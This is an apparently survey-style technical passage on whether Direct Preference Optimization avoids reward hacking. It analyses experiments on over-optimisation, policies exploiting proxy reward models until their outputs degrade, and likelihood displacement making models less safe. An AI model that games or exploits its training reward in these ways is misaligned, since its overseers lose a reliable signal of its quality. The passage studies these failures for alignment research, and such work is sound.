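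DPO's implicit reward can't be used the way the proxy score is used in reinforcement learning, because its average over the policy's own answers is just beta times the KL divergence from the reference policy. That average rises as the policy moves further from the reference, even if the answers are getting worse. For DPO, the proxy objective is the preference loss.

In theory, DPO and the two-stage method arrive at the same policy if both can represent the necessary functions, have enough data and reach their exact optimum. Under those conditions, DPO overrates any answer that the reward model overrates, and both policies produce it too often. With limited data, the two methods can produce different policies, since a reward model and a policy may extrapolate differently to answers outside the dataset.

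*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that omitting the reward model is harmful, because a trained reward model smooths out noise and typically gives scores within a limited range, while DPO's implicit reward is unbounded. The claim about range is doubtful, because the usual reward model ends in a plain linear layer, which has no built-in limit either. DPO's implicit reward does have an upper limit for each answer, because no answer's probability can exceed 1, but it has no lower limit, and DPO can keep lowering the probability of a rejected answer.

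### The dispute over DPO and reward hacking

DPO outperformed PPO in the first experiments, but these didn't test whether it prevents reward hacking. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO had a win rate of about 61% against human-written summaries, compared with 57% for PPO. In a simpler task, writing positive film reviews, a sentiment classifier defined the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. That version of PPO had no imperfect proxy to over-optimise, so DPO's lead over it must have come from more efficient optimisation, not from avoiding reward hacking.

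Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's win rate in dialogue dipped slightly during training, and left open whether this was over-optimisation. Another early reaction, in 2023, was a tentative guess that reward hacking had changed from an explicit problem to an implicit one. DPO starts from the KL-penalised objective of reinforcement learning, so on this view the resulting policy should have similar incentives. The same reaction proposed testing the guess by repeating Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment with DPO.

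Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, take the opposite view. They argue that reward over-optimisation happens when a policy explores, produces unfamiliar answers and receives inflated scores for them. DPO has no exploration and no reward model, so they conclude that the problem "does not arise in this context" and attribute DPO's failures to overfitting. They compare DPO with their own reinforcement learning method, which discourages tokens the preference data make implausible.

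As evidence, they report that DPO beat PPO in 62% of comparisons and the initial model in 66%. They attribute PPO's poor performance to severe over-optimisation. But their standard PPO baseline was weak because it had no KL penalty, and beating a policy that over-optimised badly doesn't show that DPO avoided over-optimisation. Their own method won about 74% of comparisons with DPO, which they attribute to DPO's inability to explore new answers. They also acknowledge a report that DPO can produce policies biased towards answers outside the training distribution, which makes the problem look less like ordinary overfitting.

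Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, hold that the implicit reward "can still be exploited". They cite two earlier papers for this claim and don't test it separately, but their experiments include a DPO run. In that run, a model with 1 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts, and a gold reward model compared its summaries with human-written ones. DPO's win rate peaked at 52.3% and ended at 49.2%, while a reinforcement learning baseline fell much further, from a peak of 55.8% to 21.0%. DPO's fall of three points is weak evidence of over-optimisation, because the highest of many noisy measurements will usually lie above the last one, and Ono and colleagues don't report how much DPO's results vary between runs.

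Other papers differ on whether DPO avoids reward hacking, though they often address the question only in passing. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* presents DPO as a response to several difficulties of reinforcement learning, including reward hacking. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* lists DPO-based algorithms with proofs of robustness against reward hacking, which would be unnecessary if plain DPO were immune. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC.

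*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), by contrast, found no consistent evidence of reward hacking after repeated rounds of DPO with improved answers in the training data. It relied on benchmark scores for mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness, which stayed largely stable. These scores are good evidence against a broad loss of ability but much weaker evidence against padding or flattery, since a model can pad its answers and still solve the problems correctly.

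### What the parties mean by reward hacking

Much of this disagreement arises because people use "reward hacking" to mean three different things: exploiting a scorer, over-optimisation, and learning biases in the labels. DPO could avoid one of these problems and still have another.

Dai and colleagues use both "reward hacking" and "reward over-optimisation" to mean a policy exploiting a reward model's imperfections. By that definition, the case that DPO avoids reward hacking is almost immediate, because DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs without using a reward model to score new answers.

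They also have good evidence that this kind of exploitation occurs in reinforcement learning. Across three PPO runs, they paired the policy's answers with the initial model's and checked the proxy's choices against a gold model's. The proxy picked the better answer 72% to 76% of the time when the answers contained only tokens that the preference data made plausible, but 58% to 62% when they contained other tokens. Gao and colleagues had inferred such errors from the shape of their curves, whereas this comparison shows them directly.

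Exploiting an implicit reward is harder to define than exploiting a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning, the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, but in DPO each update changes both the policy and the implicit reward. One could freeze the implicit reward of a finished DPO policy and train a second policy against it. With the same reference policy and beta, the second policy could not improve on the first, which is already optimal under those settings. With a smaller beta, the second policy might learn to produce answers that the implicit reward scores too highly.

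One could test the original policy by collecting the answers whose probability rose most during training and having people rate them. If many were poor, the implicit reward would have overrated them, whether or not one calls this exploitation. The case for DPO also weakens if training uses a scorer again, as it can in online variants. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), for example, studies how offline DPO training affects the severity of reward hacking when training later continues online.

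Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. It happens if the preference loss keeps improving while people's considered judgement of the answers gets worse. The relevant evidence is measurements of both quantities across a series of checkpoints, or across policies at different KL divergences.

Such a series would also help test the overfitting explanation. If the loss on held-out pairs starts to rise when quality starts to fall, overfitting is a reasonable diagnosis, and stopping at the lowest held-out loss should prevent most of the decline. If the held-out loss is still falling while quality declines, memorised training pairs can't be the whole explanation. Even a clear case of overfitting might not settle the argument, because Dai and colleagues call it "a different manner of over-optimization".

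Learning label bias is another distinct problem, because the fault is already in the data. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) discuss traits such as length and sycophancy that preference-trained models learn because those traits correlate with the labels, and note that both RLHF and DPO produce wordy policies. They use "reward hacking" to describe what happens when suppressing one such trait shifts the policy towards another. A policy that minimises the DPO loss learns the annotators' preference for longer answers just as a reward model does. This can happen without errors on unfamiliar answers, and the policy may do well on held-out pairs from the same annotators.

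To detect this, researchers need judges who don't share the annotators' bias, or pairs of answers of equal length. The choice of judge can change the result for the same answers. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare DPO's summaries with PPO's. DPO won 47% of the time when they asked which summary was better, and 54% when they also asked which was more concise. Human judges chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

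## Measured decline in methods without a reward model

To find out whether a direct preference method over-optimises, researchers have to train policies to different distances from the reference policy and judge their answers at each distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) reports the main experiment of this kind.

The researchers trained three models from Pythia, a family of openly released research models, to summarise Reddit posts. The models had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on the task, the researchers trained each model for a single pass through 92,000 preference pairs. They repeated this preference training for each combination of three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of beta, which produced 63 final policies, and they also tested four checkpoints from partway through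 training. To measure win rates, they used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

With all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Lowering beta, which loosens the KL constraint, helped at first, but past the peak it moved the policy further from the reference model and made its summaries worse.

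The same pattern appeared within single runs. When the constraint was loose, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies did best in the first quarter of the pass and got worse over the rest, while their KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of the pass is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150, so these policies peaked soon after it reached its full value. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the researchers tested few checkpoints. The smaller models also tended to decline after the first quarter.

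A shorter test with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, gave similar results for DPO and SLiC. The decline is therefore not limited to Pythia or to Reddit summaries.

The researchers also plotted win rates against the average drop in the log probability of the chosen answers in held-out pairs. If the reference policy was fine-tuned on answers like these, this drop approximates a KL divergence averaged over the reference policy's answers instead of the trained policy's. Win rates again rose and then fell as this drop grew. The policies with the highest win rates therefore made the chosen answers less likely than before preference training, so a fall in their probability doesn't by itself mean that training has gone wrong.

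### Model size and choice of loss

The smallest model did worst. With the same beta, it moved much further from the reference policy than the larger models, and its quality started to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues trained policies against a separate proxy reward model and found that the size of the proxy mattered, while policy size made little difference. A DPO policy supplies its own implicit reward, so a larger policy comes with a larger reward model. If that explains the size effect in DPO, the two experiments agree, even though they seem to conflict.

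IPO over-optimised less than the other losses, and at the largest model size it showed little or no over-optimisation. The paper that introduced IPO had given a theoretical reason to expect this. When a pair has only one label, the DPO loss treats the preference as unanimous. No finite margin minimises the loss in that case, so the KL constraint isn't effectively enforced. IPO avoids this by setting a target margin.

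SLiC complicates this explanation because it performed much like DPO, even though its loss also stops falling once the margin reaches 1. This may be because the SLiC loss is flat beyond that point and so doesn't reduce a margin that overshoots, but the experiments didn't test this.

Part of IPO's advantage may come from staying closer to the reference policy. At the same beta, it generally ended with a lower KL divergence than DPO, and a larger beta would have kept DPO closer too. The results are good evidence that beta controls KL divergence more reliably in IPO, but weaker evidence that an IPO policy is better than a DPO policy at the same KL divergence.

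### Held-out accuracy and answer quality

A developer who can't have every checkpoint judged might keep the one that best predicts held-out labels. The researchers tested this approach by measuring how often the implicit reward was higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO, there was a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both predicted the labels better and wrote better summaries. It disappeared among models of the same size. The preference loss didn't predict the win rate any better than accuracy did.

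Accuracy depends on how the policy ranks summaries already in the dataset, while the win rate depends on the summaries the policy writes. A policy could rank three quarters of the held-out pairs correctly and still write rambling text 10% of the time, and its accuracy would not reflect this if no pair contained text like that.

The test could have missed a weak relationship. With 256 pairs, an accuracy of about 70% has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, which is enough to hide small differences between checkpoints. But a relationship that weak would be of little use for choosing checkpoints.

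### What the fitted curve shows

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fits Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to its results, with the win rate in place of the gold reward. The typical error is half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, which the paper calls somewhat surprising. The fit does not establish that direct methods and reinforcement learning decline for the same reason.

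But a quadratic in d, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well. Apart from a possible constant, that is the formula Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, so we can't tell from the data which of their two laws applies. Most of the improvement seems to come from taking the square root.

The two curves are hard to tell apart near the peak. Between half and twice the peak's distance, a suitable quadratic differs from the logarithmic curve by at most 2.5% of that curve's peak height. If training had raised the win rate by 30 points at the peak, the curves would differ by less than one point, whereas a win rate near 50% measured on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points.

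The formula therefore conveniently summarises the results, but it isn't evidence of a shared cause, because many processes that help at first and later do harm would produce a similar hump. The researchers say that the causes may differ, since direct methods don't use a separate reward model to score unfamiliar answers.

### Whether this is only overfitting

Dai and colleagues attribute DPO's failures to overfitting, but the timing of the decline makes it unlikely that the policy is just memorising its training pairs. No pair repeats during a single pass, so the policy can't lower its loss by recalling labels. It may still fit noise in individual batches, but on average each update reduces the loss on pairs from the same distribution, including those outside the training set.

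After their peak, the loosely constrained policies trained on about 69,000 new pairs, which made their summaries worse. If memorisation were the cause, more data should have helped.

Overfitting should also show up in the held-out loss, but the researchers found no strong relationship between loss and win rate. This is evidence against overfitting as a full explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the comparison pools checkpoints from many runs instead of tracking the loss within a single run.

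A related objection is that the experiments on direct methods don't show policies improving on the proxy as they got worse, whereas Gao and colleagues could plot the proxy score rising while the gold reward fell. The experiments on direct methods plot win rate against KL divergence, which shows only that policies far from the reference did worse. Adding random noise to a network's parameters would also increase its KL divergence and lower its win rate, but that would not be over-optimisation.

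Noise wouldn't explain why quality rises first, so training on the preference loss must improve answers early on. Unstable training or a poor learning rate could still contribute to the later decline. The experiments therefore firmly establish that further training on fresh preference pairs can make a policy's answers worse, but they give less direct evidence that the preference loss was still improving while the answers got worse, which the strict definition of over-optimisation requires.

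### Small models and a model judge

The researchers say that limited computing power kept them from testing larger models. Susceptibility fell with size over the range they tested, so the rapid decline at 1 billion parameters is a poor guide to current models, which are far larger. But the problem persisted at 6.9 billion parameters, at least for DPO and SLiC, and three sizes are too few to show where it would disappear. The gold rating also fell steeply under the DPO loss in 2026 runs by Raychev and colleagues, so the pattern isn't confined to these experiments, but those runs relied on model judges during training.

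GPT-4 Turbo, rather than people, judged the summaries in the Pythia experiments. The researchers randomly swapped the order of the two summaries to cancel its known bias towards one position, but it may still have favoured some styles. The shape of the curve is more trustworthy than the height or exact position of its peak, because a consistent style bias would affect every checkpoint. But if training steadily strengthened a trait that GPT-4 Turbo marked down and people didn't mind, the decline would look worse than it was.

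The sampling temperature also matters. The policies generated summaries at a temperature of 1, which samples words from a policy's own probabilities without further favouring the likeliest ones. This matches the definition of KL divergence, but it also means that any low-quality answer to which a policy gives some probability can appear. A lower temperature might hide part of the decline by making unlikely words rarer.

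### Direct comparisons with reinforcement learning

None of these experiments included a reinforcement learning run, so they can't show which approach declines more. Ono and colleagues did compare the two on the Reddit task, using the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Their 8-billion-parameter gold reward model also labelled the preference pairs. Before preference training, the policy's summaries beat the human-written ones 15.7% of the time.

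| Method | Best win rate during training | Win rate at the end | Share of the peak gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.3% | 49.2% | 92% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 21.0% | 13% |
| Reinforcement learning with protection | 62.1% | 60.0% | 95% |

Plain reinforcement learning reached a higher peak than DPO and then lost nearly all of its gain. One of its final summaries, of a post about letting a girl down gently, was a string of fragments separated by slashes. Which method looks better therefore depends on when training stops. With perfect early stopping, reinforcement learning would have slightly outperformed DPO.

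The reinforcement learning algorithm generates eight summaries of each post and scores them with the proxy reward model. It then makes summaries that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Ono and colleagues argue that much of the damage comes from summaries that the proxy scores on the wrong side of the average, because the update then changes their probability in the wrong direction.

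Their protection, called SignCert-PO, gives less weight to summaries whose side of the average is uncertain. It calculates how much the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to change to move a summary to the other side:

radius = distance of the score from the group average / distance of the features from the group's average features

The features are the numbers that the last layer converts into a score. The algorithm then multiplies the summary's usual update by

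1 − ε / radius

where ε sets how cautious the method is. With ε at 0.2, a summary that scores 1 point above average at a feature distance of 2 has a radius of 0.5 and a multiplier of 0.6. A summary only 0.3 points above average at the same feature distance has a radius of 0.15 and a multiplier of −0.33, so the algorithm makes it slightly less likely even though the proxy liked it. In the best setting for this model, about 40% of the summaries in each batch had a negative multiplier.

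As plain reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own summaries fell towards 50%, no better than guessing. With protection, it stayed around 60%. This suggests that the collapse came largely from the policy exploiting the proxy, a separate scorer that DPO doesn't have.

Ono and colleagues tried five KL penalty strengths as well as no penalty, and reported the setting with the best win rate, so the collapse wasn't due to leaving out the usual penalty. It did depend on how much preference data the proxy was trained on. The result in the table used one pair per post, or 116,000 pairs. With roughly five times as many pairs, plain reinforcement learning finished at 63.3%, well above DPO's result in the table.

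Larger models also avoided the collapse on this task. Plain reinforcement learning raised the win rate from 25.2% to 63.6% for a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters, and from 46.4% to 87.3% for one with 6.9 billion. GPT-4.1 Nano was the judge in these runs, so the win rates aren't comparable with those in the table. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, the method lowered the win rate from 37.8% to 26.9% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 47.9% to 42.3% for one with 3 billion.

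Ono and colleagues ran DPO only on the smallest Pythia model, where the proxy was weak. Their comparison therefore shows that DPO avoided a collapse in that setting, but not how it would compare when the proxy is good. They also tried several values of beta for DPO and reported the best. That is a fair way to compare methods, but it tends to hide over-optimisation, because the decline in the Pythia experiments with seven betas appeared mainly at the looser settings. The three-point drop in the table is weak evidence of how DPO performs with a badly chosen beta.

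The drop is also small in absolute terms. Ono and colleagues compare sample outputs on 512 evaluation prompts. If the win rates are also based on 512 prompts, the fall from 52.3% to 49.2% amounts to 16 fewer wins under the gold model.

The win rates depend heavily on the judge. When Ono and colleagues had other models assess the protected policy, its win rate was 78.5% with GPT-4.1 Nano and 43.7% with Gemma 3, compared with 60.0% with the original gold model. The ranking of the reinforcement learning methods stayed the same, but Ono and colleagues didn't report these checks for DPO.

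DPO beat PPO in Dai and colleagues' comparison, which used a larger policy, Alpaca-7B. PPO had no KL penalty, and its proxy reward models had at most 2.7 billion parameters and were trained on 30,000 relabelled examples.

Ono and colleagues also tested Dai and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, which had beaten DPO in the original experiments. On the smallest Pythia model it finished at 40.4%, below DPO's 49.2%. Ono and colleagues found no public implementation, so they wrote their own, and they used a different task and different models. The result therefore isn't a failed replication, but it does mean that the ranking of DPO and protected reinforcement learning varies with the method of protection and the experimental setting.

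## How probability moves to answers that were never compared

The DPO loss depends on each preference pair only through the margin, which is beta times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, log(policy / reference). The loss can therefore improve while both answers become less likely, and the probability they lose goes to other answers. The loss does not depend on the quality of those other answers, which could explain how the Pythia policies got worse while training on fresh preference pairs.

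### What the loss leaves open

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* illustrates the problem with one prompt and three possible answers. One label prefers y1 to y2, another prefers y2 to y1, and nobody compares y3 with anything. Suppose the reference policy gives y1 and y2 equal probability. If m is the margin of y1 over y2, the total DPO loss is

log(1 + exp(−m)) + log(1 + exp(m))

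This loss is lowest when m is zero, which happens whenever the trained policy also gives y1 and y2 equal probability. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) therefore both reach the minimum. The policy (0, 0, 1) reaches it only as a limit, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The loss is the same whether y3 is an excellent answer or gibberish.

The general argument uses a matrix with one row for each comparison and one column for each possible answer to each prompt. A row contains +1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected one and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the matrix by the list of log-ratios, and then by beta, gives all the margins. Some changes to that list leave every margin unchanged, and these changes form the matrix's null space. In the example, the rows are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). Lowering the log-ratios of y1 and y2 by the same amount changes neither margin,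 and the probability of y3 can then rise to bring the total back to one.

Real datasets leave the probabilities of far more answers undetermined. The 92,000 pairs in the Pythia experiments fix at most 92,000 independent combinations of log-ratios, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^235 different texts of 50 tokens.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives conflicting labels as a way to meet the conditions of its proof, but probability can move to uncompared answers even without conflicting labels. With the single row (1, −1, 0), lowering the log-ratios of both compared answers equally leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Conflicting labels give the loss a finite minimum that several policies share. Without them, the loss keeps falling as the margin between the two log-ratios grows, but at any given margin the probabilities of both compared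 answers can still shrink together.

### Why training uses this freedom

Because of the null space, bad policies can have a low loss, but training won't necessarily reach them, and in a very simple model it doesn't. Suppose the policy stores a separate score for each answer, exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one. A gradient step on one pair raises the chosen answer's score, lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount and doesn't change y3's score. If all three answers start at 33% and the step changes the two scores by 0.5 each, the chosen answer's probability rises to 51%, the rejected one's falls to 19%, and y3's falls slightly, to 31%. With the two conflicting labels, the gradients cancel and the policy doesn't change.

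A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so an update on one pair also changes the next-word probabilities in many other answers. These changes affect the policy's behaviour more than any probability the pair itself loses, which is negligible for long answers. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 6 × 10^−61.

The same researchers tracked where the probability goes in a small recurrent network that makes three choices in a row from three options each, so it can produce 27 sequences. They first taught it to imitate three of these sequences, then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC on a single preference pair made from two of the three. With all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the pair, often to just a few of them. The general pattern held with beta at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

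Repeated DPO runs gave noisy and differing results, and in one run the chosen sequence kept much of its probability. Such variation is expected if the loss does not determine the outcome. But training on a single preference pair is an extreme case, which the researchers chose to exaggerate the shortage of data.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports a slightly richer test with eight prompts and eight answers, small neural networks as the policy and the reward model, and preference pairs that covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but PPO with a KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

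### What the two-stage method adds

In the three-answer example, the two-stage method has no better information about y3 than DPO does, because a reward model's loss also depends only on score differences between compared answers. The reward model can give y3 any score, and if the score is high enough, the optimal policy produces y3 almost every time.

It does make moving towards y3 more expensive. Suppose the reference policy writes y3 once in a million times. A policy that writes it 90% of the time can still reach the lowest possible DPO loss if it keeps y1 and y2 in balance. In the two-stage method that policy is optimal only if the reward model scores y3 above the other answers by

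beta × log(9,000,000)

This is 16 points when beta is 1 but only 1.6 points when beta is 0.1, so a weak penalty gives little protection against a badly wrong reward model.

The penalty also takes effect during training, because the algorithm computes it on answers that the policy has just written. If y3 has come to appear once in a hundred answers, it will soon be in a batch, and its log-ratio will then reduce the reward by 9.2 times beta. DPO doesn't compute a penalty on newly written answers, so y3 can become common without affecting the loss.

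Xu and colleagues prove that every policy the two-stage method can produce also minimises the DPO loss, and claim that some policies that minimise the loss can't be produced by that method. In their example, y1 is labelled better than y2, there are no other labels, and the reference policy gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss. The two-stage method can't produce this policy, because its own optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor, which leaves y3 at zero.

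The counterexample requires a probability of exactly zero, but a language model gives every text some probability. A policy with a low DPO loss is therefore optimal for its own implicit reward, and a reward model with no limit on its scores could have learned the same reward from the same labels. Under those conditions, the two methods allow the same policies, apart from limiting cases, but training tends to find different ones with each method.

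In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show that the methods differ if the reward model's scores are bounded. Their analysis concerns coverage, the extent to which the data include the kinds of answer that the trained policy may give. They assume that the data come from the reference policy. For each answer, they divide the probability under a given policy by the probability under the reference policy, and they measure coverage by the largest such ratio. Global coverage means that this ratio stays below a constant C for every possible policy, so the reference policy must give every answer a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

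If the learned reward is accurate on average over the reference policy's answers, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

C × √(mean squared error of the implicit reward)

For the two-stage method, the smaller constant from local coverage can replace C because bounded scores limit how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy. The optimal policy's average score, minus its KL penalty, must be at least the reference policy's average score, since the reference policy has no penalty. If scores lie between −R and R, the average score can rise by at most 2R, so the KL divergence is at most 2R/beta.

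Song and colleagues also show how DPO can fail without global coverage. Suppose the reference policy produces only y1 and y2, and the implicit reward is too low by 0.01 for both. With beta at 0.1, their probabilities are multiplied by exp(−0.1), and the remaining 9.5% goes to y3, an answer the reference policy never produces. This makes the KL divergence infinite and the KL-penalised objective minus infinity. They prove a similar result for IPO.

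That infinite loss comes entirely from the KL term and would occur even if y3 were an excellent answer. A real language model gives no answer a probability of exactly zero, but C would still be at least 10^235 for the 50-token texts above, so DPO's guarantee would be useless in practice. The two-stage limit can also be very loose. With R at 5 and beta at 0.1, it is 100 nats, while the DPO policies in Song and colleagues' experiments moved only 45 to 69 nats. They acknowledge that errors can grow exponentially even when KL divergence is bounded.

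In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) also attribute DPO's weak guarantees to its need for coverage of all policies. They propose a pessimistic ensemble that needs coverage of only one.

### Adding the penalty to DPO

If the missing penalty on the policy's own answers causes the problem, adding it to DPO should help. Song and colleagues did this with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which combines the ordinary DPO loss on the preference pairs with a KL penalty. The policy writes new answers, which need no labels because they are used only to estimate the KL divergence.

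| Model, summarising Reddit posts | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

GPT-4 judged the summaries, and each figure is an average over three runs. In a separate test with Meta's open 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DPO lowered the average score on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO's score was 8.09.

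These results support the explanation, although some of the gain may come from staying closer to the reference policy, which a larger beta might also have achieved. HyPO still fell short of published PPO results on the summarisation task. Song and colleagues say their theory may therefore be incomplete, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than an implicit one.

The fit between the reference policy and the preference data also matters. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a dataset about safe and helpful answers. The model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time before preference training, 55.4% after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. When they first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the same dataset, the rate after DPO was 71.8%. They attribute this improvement to a better match between the model and the data, but the safer starting point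 may explain part of it.

The study's hardest test was a set of competitive programming problems. Before preference training, a 34-billion-parameter code model solved 15.2% of the test problems. After one pass of DPO on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the problems, it solved none and wrote many meaningless snippets. PPO raised the share to 22.4%, but its reward came from running the programs against test cases, so it had no learned reward model to exploit.

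PPO also needed careful tuning, so computing a KL penalty on the policy's own answers doesn't by itself make training work. On the introductory problems of another programming benchmark, a basic version lowered the share solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. The share rose to 44.4% only with larger batches and other changes.

### Labels that look certain

The usual practice of collecting one label per pair can also push the trained policy far from the reference policy. With a single label, even a 73% to 27% preference looks unanimous, and training can then always lower the DPO loss by widening the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, whatever the value of beta.

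Azar, Rowland and colleagues developed IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to address this problem. A reward model trained on the same label would also have an infinite gap at the exact minimum of its loss. In practice it underfits, partly because similar pairs carry opposite labels, so its gaps stay finite. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* summarises the argument that removing the learned reward also removes this regularisation, so DPO may converge on a policy that always gives the same answer.

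The table shows, for a pair with one label, how much the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one would grow at the exact optimum. The two-stage column assumes the reward model has learned a gap of 1.

| Beta | Two-stage method | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 2.7 times | no limit |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 148 times | no limit |

The argument shows that the margin depends on when training stops as well as on beta, so a large beta gives less control than it appears to. It doesn't show that DPO must collapse, because a run usually stops after one pass through the data, long before any margin becomes infinite, and a policy can underfit its data just as a reward model can.

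DPO in effect maximises the log-odds that people prefer an answer, which are 4.6 at a probability of 99%, 6.9 at 99.9% and infinite at 100%. IPO instead maximises the probability itself, which can't exceed 1, minus the KL penalty. This objective leads to a squared loss with a finite target margin. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a test on an artificial choice problem in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO avoided it.

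With one label per pair, IPO's fixed target is the same margin whether the chosen answer is slightly or vastly better. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the training signal when the answers are close in quality and weakens it when one is clearly better, which is roughly the opposite of what one would want.

IPO's target is also relative to the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still rank the rejected answer above the chosen one. For example, if the reference policy is 1,000 times as likely to generate the rejected answer as the chosen one and beta is 0.1, a policy that meets the target exactly is still about 7 times as likely to generate the rejected answer.

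IPO also has this null space, because its target fixes only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If the reference policy gives three answers equal probability and beta is again 0.1, IPO's loss is zero when the chosen answer has a probability of 50% and the rejected one 0.34%. The loss is also zero when the chosen answer has 1% and the rejected one 0.007%, which leaves almost 99% for the third answer. This fits the small-network experiment, where IPO also moved probability outside the pair.

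### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO can lower the probability of the answers that annotators chose. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and finds that it can be catastrophic, with probability moving to answers that mean the opposite. The paper reports that training models to refuse unsafe requests had this effect and made them less safe. Displacement tends to happen when the chosen and rejected answers are similar.

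A small calculation shows how training on a comparison between two similar answers can make a harmful third answer more likely. Suppose a model's internal representation places a mild refusal at 1 on some scale, a firm refusal at 2 and a harmful answer at −1, and that one parameter multiplies these values to adjust the answers' scores. The reference policy gives the mild refusal 45%, the firm one 45% and the harmful answer 10%. Annotators prefer the mild refusal to the firm one. Lowering the parameter by 1 makes the mild refusal 2.7 times as likely as the firm one, which matches their preference, but the probabilities become 33% for the mild refusal, 12% for the firm one and 55% for the harmful answer. The model has learned to refuse less firmly by favouring answers lower on the scale, and the harmful answer is the lowest.

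A real model has many parameters, and other differences between answers could offset this one. *Unintentional Unalignment* scores each pair of answers based on the similarity of the model's internal representations of them, and uses the scores to find the pairs that contribute most to displacement. Filtering out the high-scoring pairs prevented the harm, which is stronger evidence than a correlation alone.

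Arka Pal and colleagues proposed another fix, DPO-Positive, in 2024. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an extra term in the loss that keeps the chosen answer's probability high relative to the reference policy. The term reduces the margin when that probability falls below its reference value. For example, with beta at 0.1, halving the chosen answer's probability and cutting the rejected answer's to an eighth normally improves the margin by 0.14. If the penalty is three times the fall in the chosen answer's log probability, the margin becomes −0.07, so the same change makes the loss worse.

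This stops the two answers from losing probability together, but it doesn't determine how probability is distributed among other answers. A single 200-token answer starts with so little probability that keeping it at its old level leaves almost all of the distribution unconstrained. The term can help only to the extent that preserving the chosen answer's probability also preserves that of similar answers.

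### Why some fall is expected

The chosen answers' probability can also fall when training is going well, as it did for the best policies in the Pythia experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* assumes that the reference policy's answers follow the same distribution as the chosen ones. If they do, any change to the policy lowers the chosen answers' average log probability.

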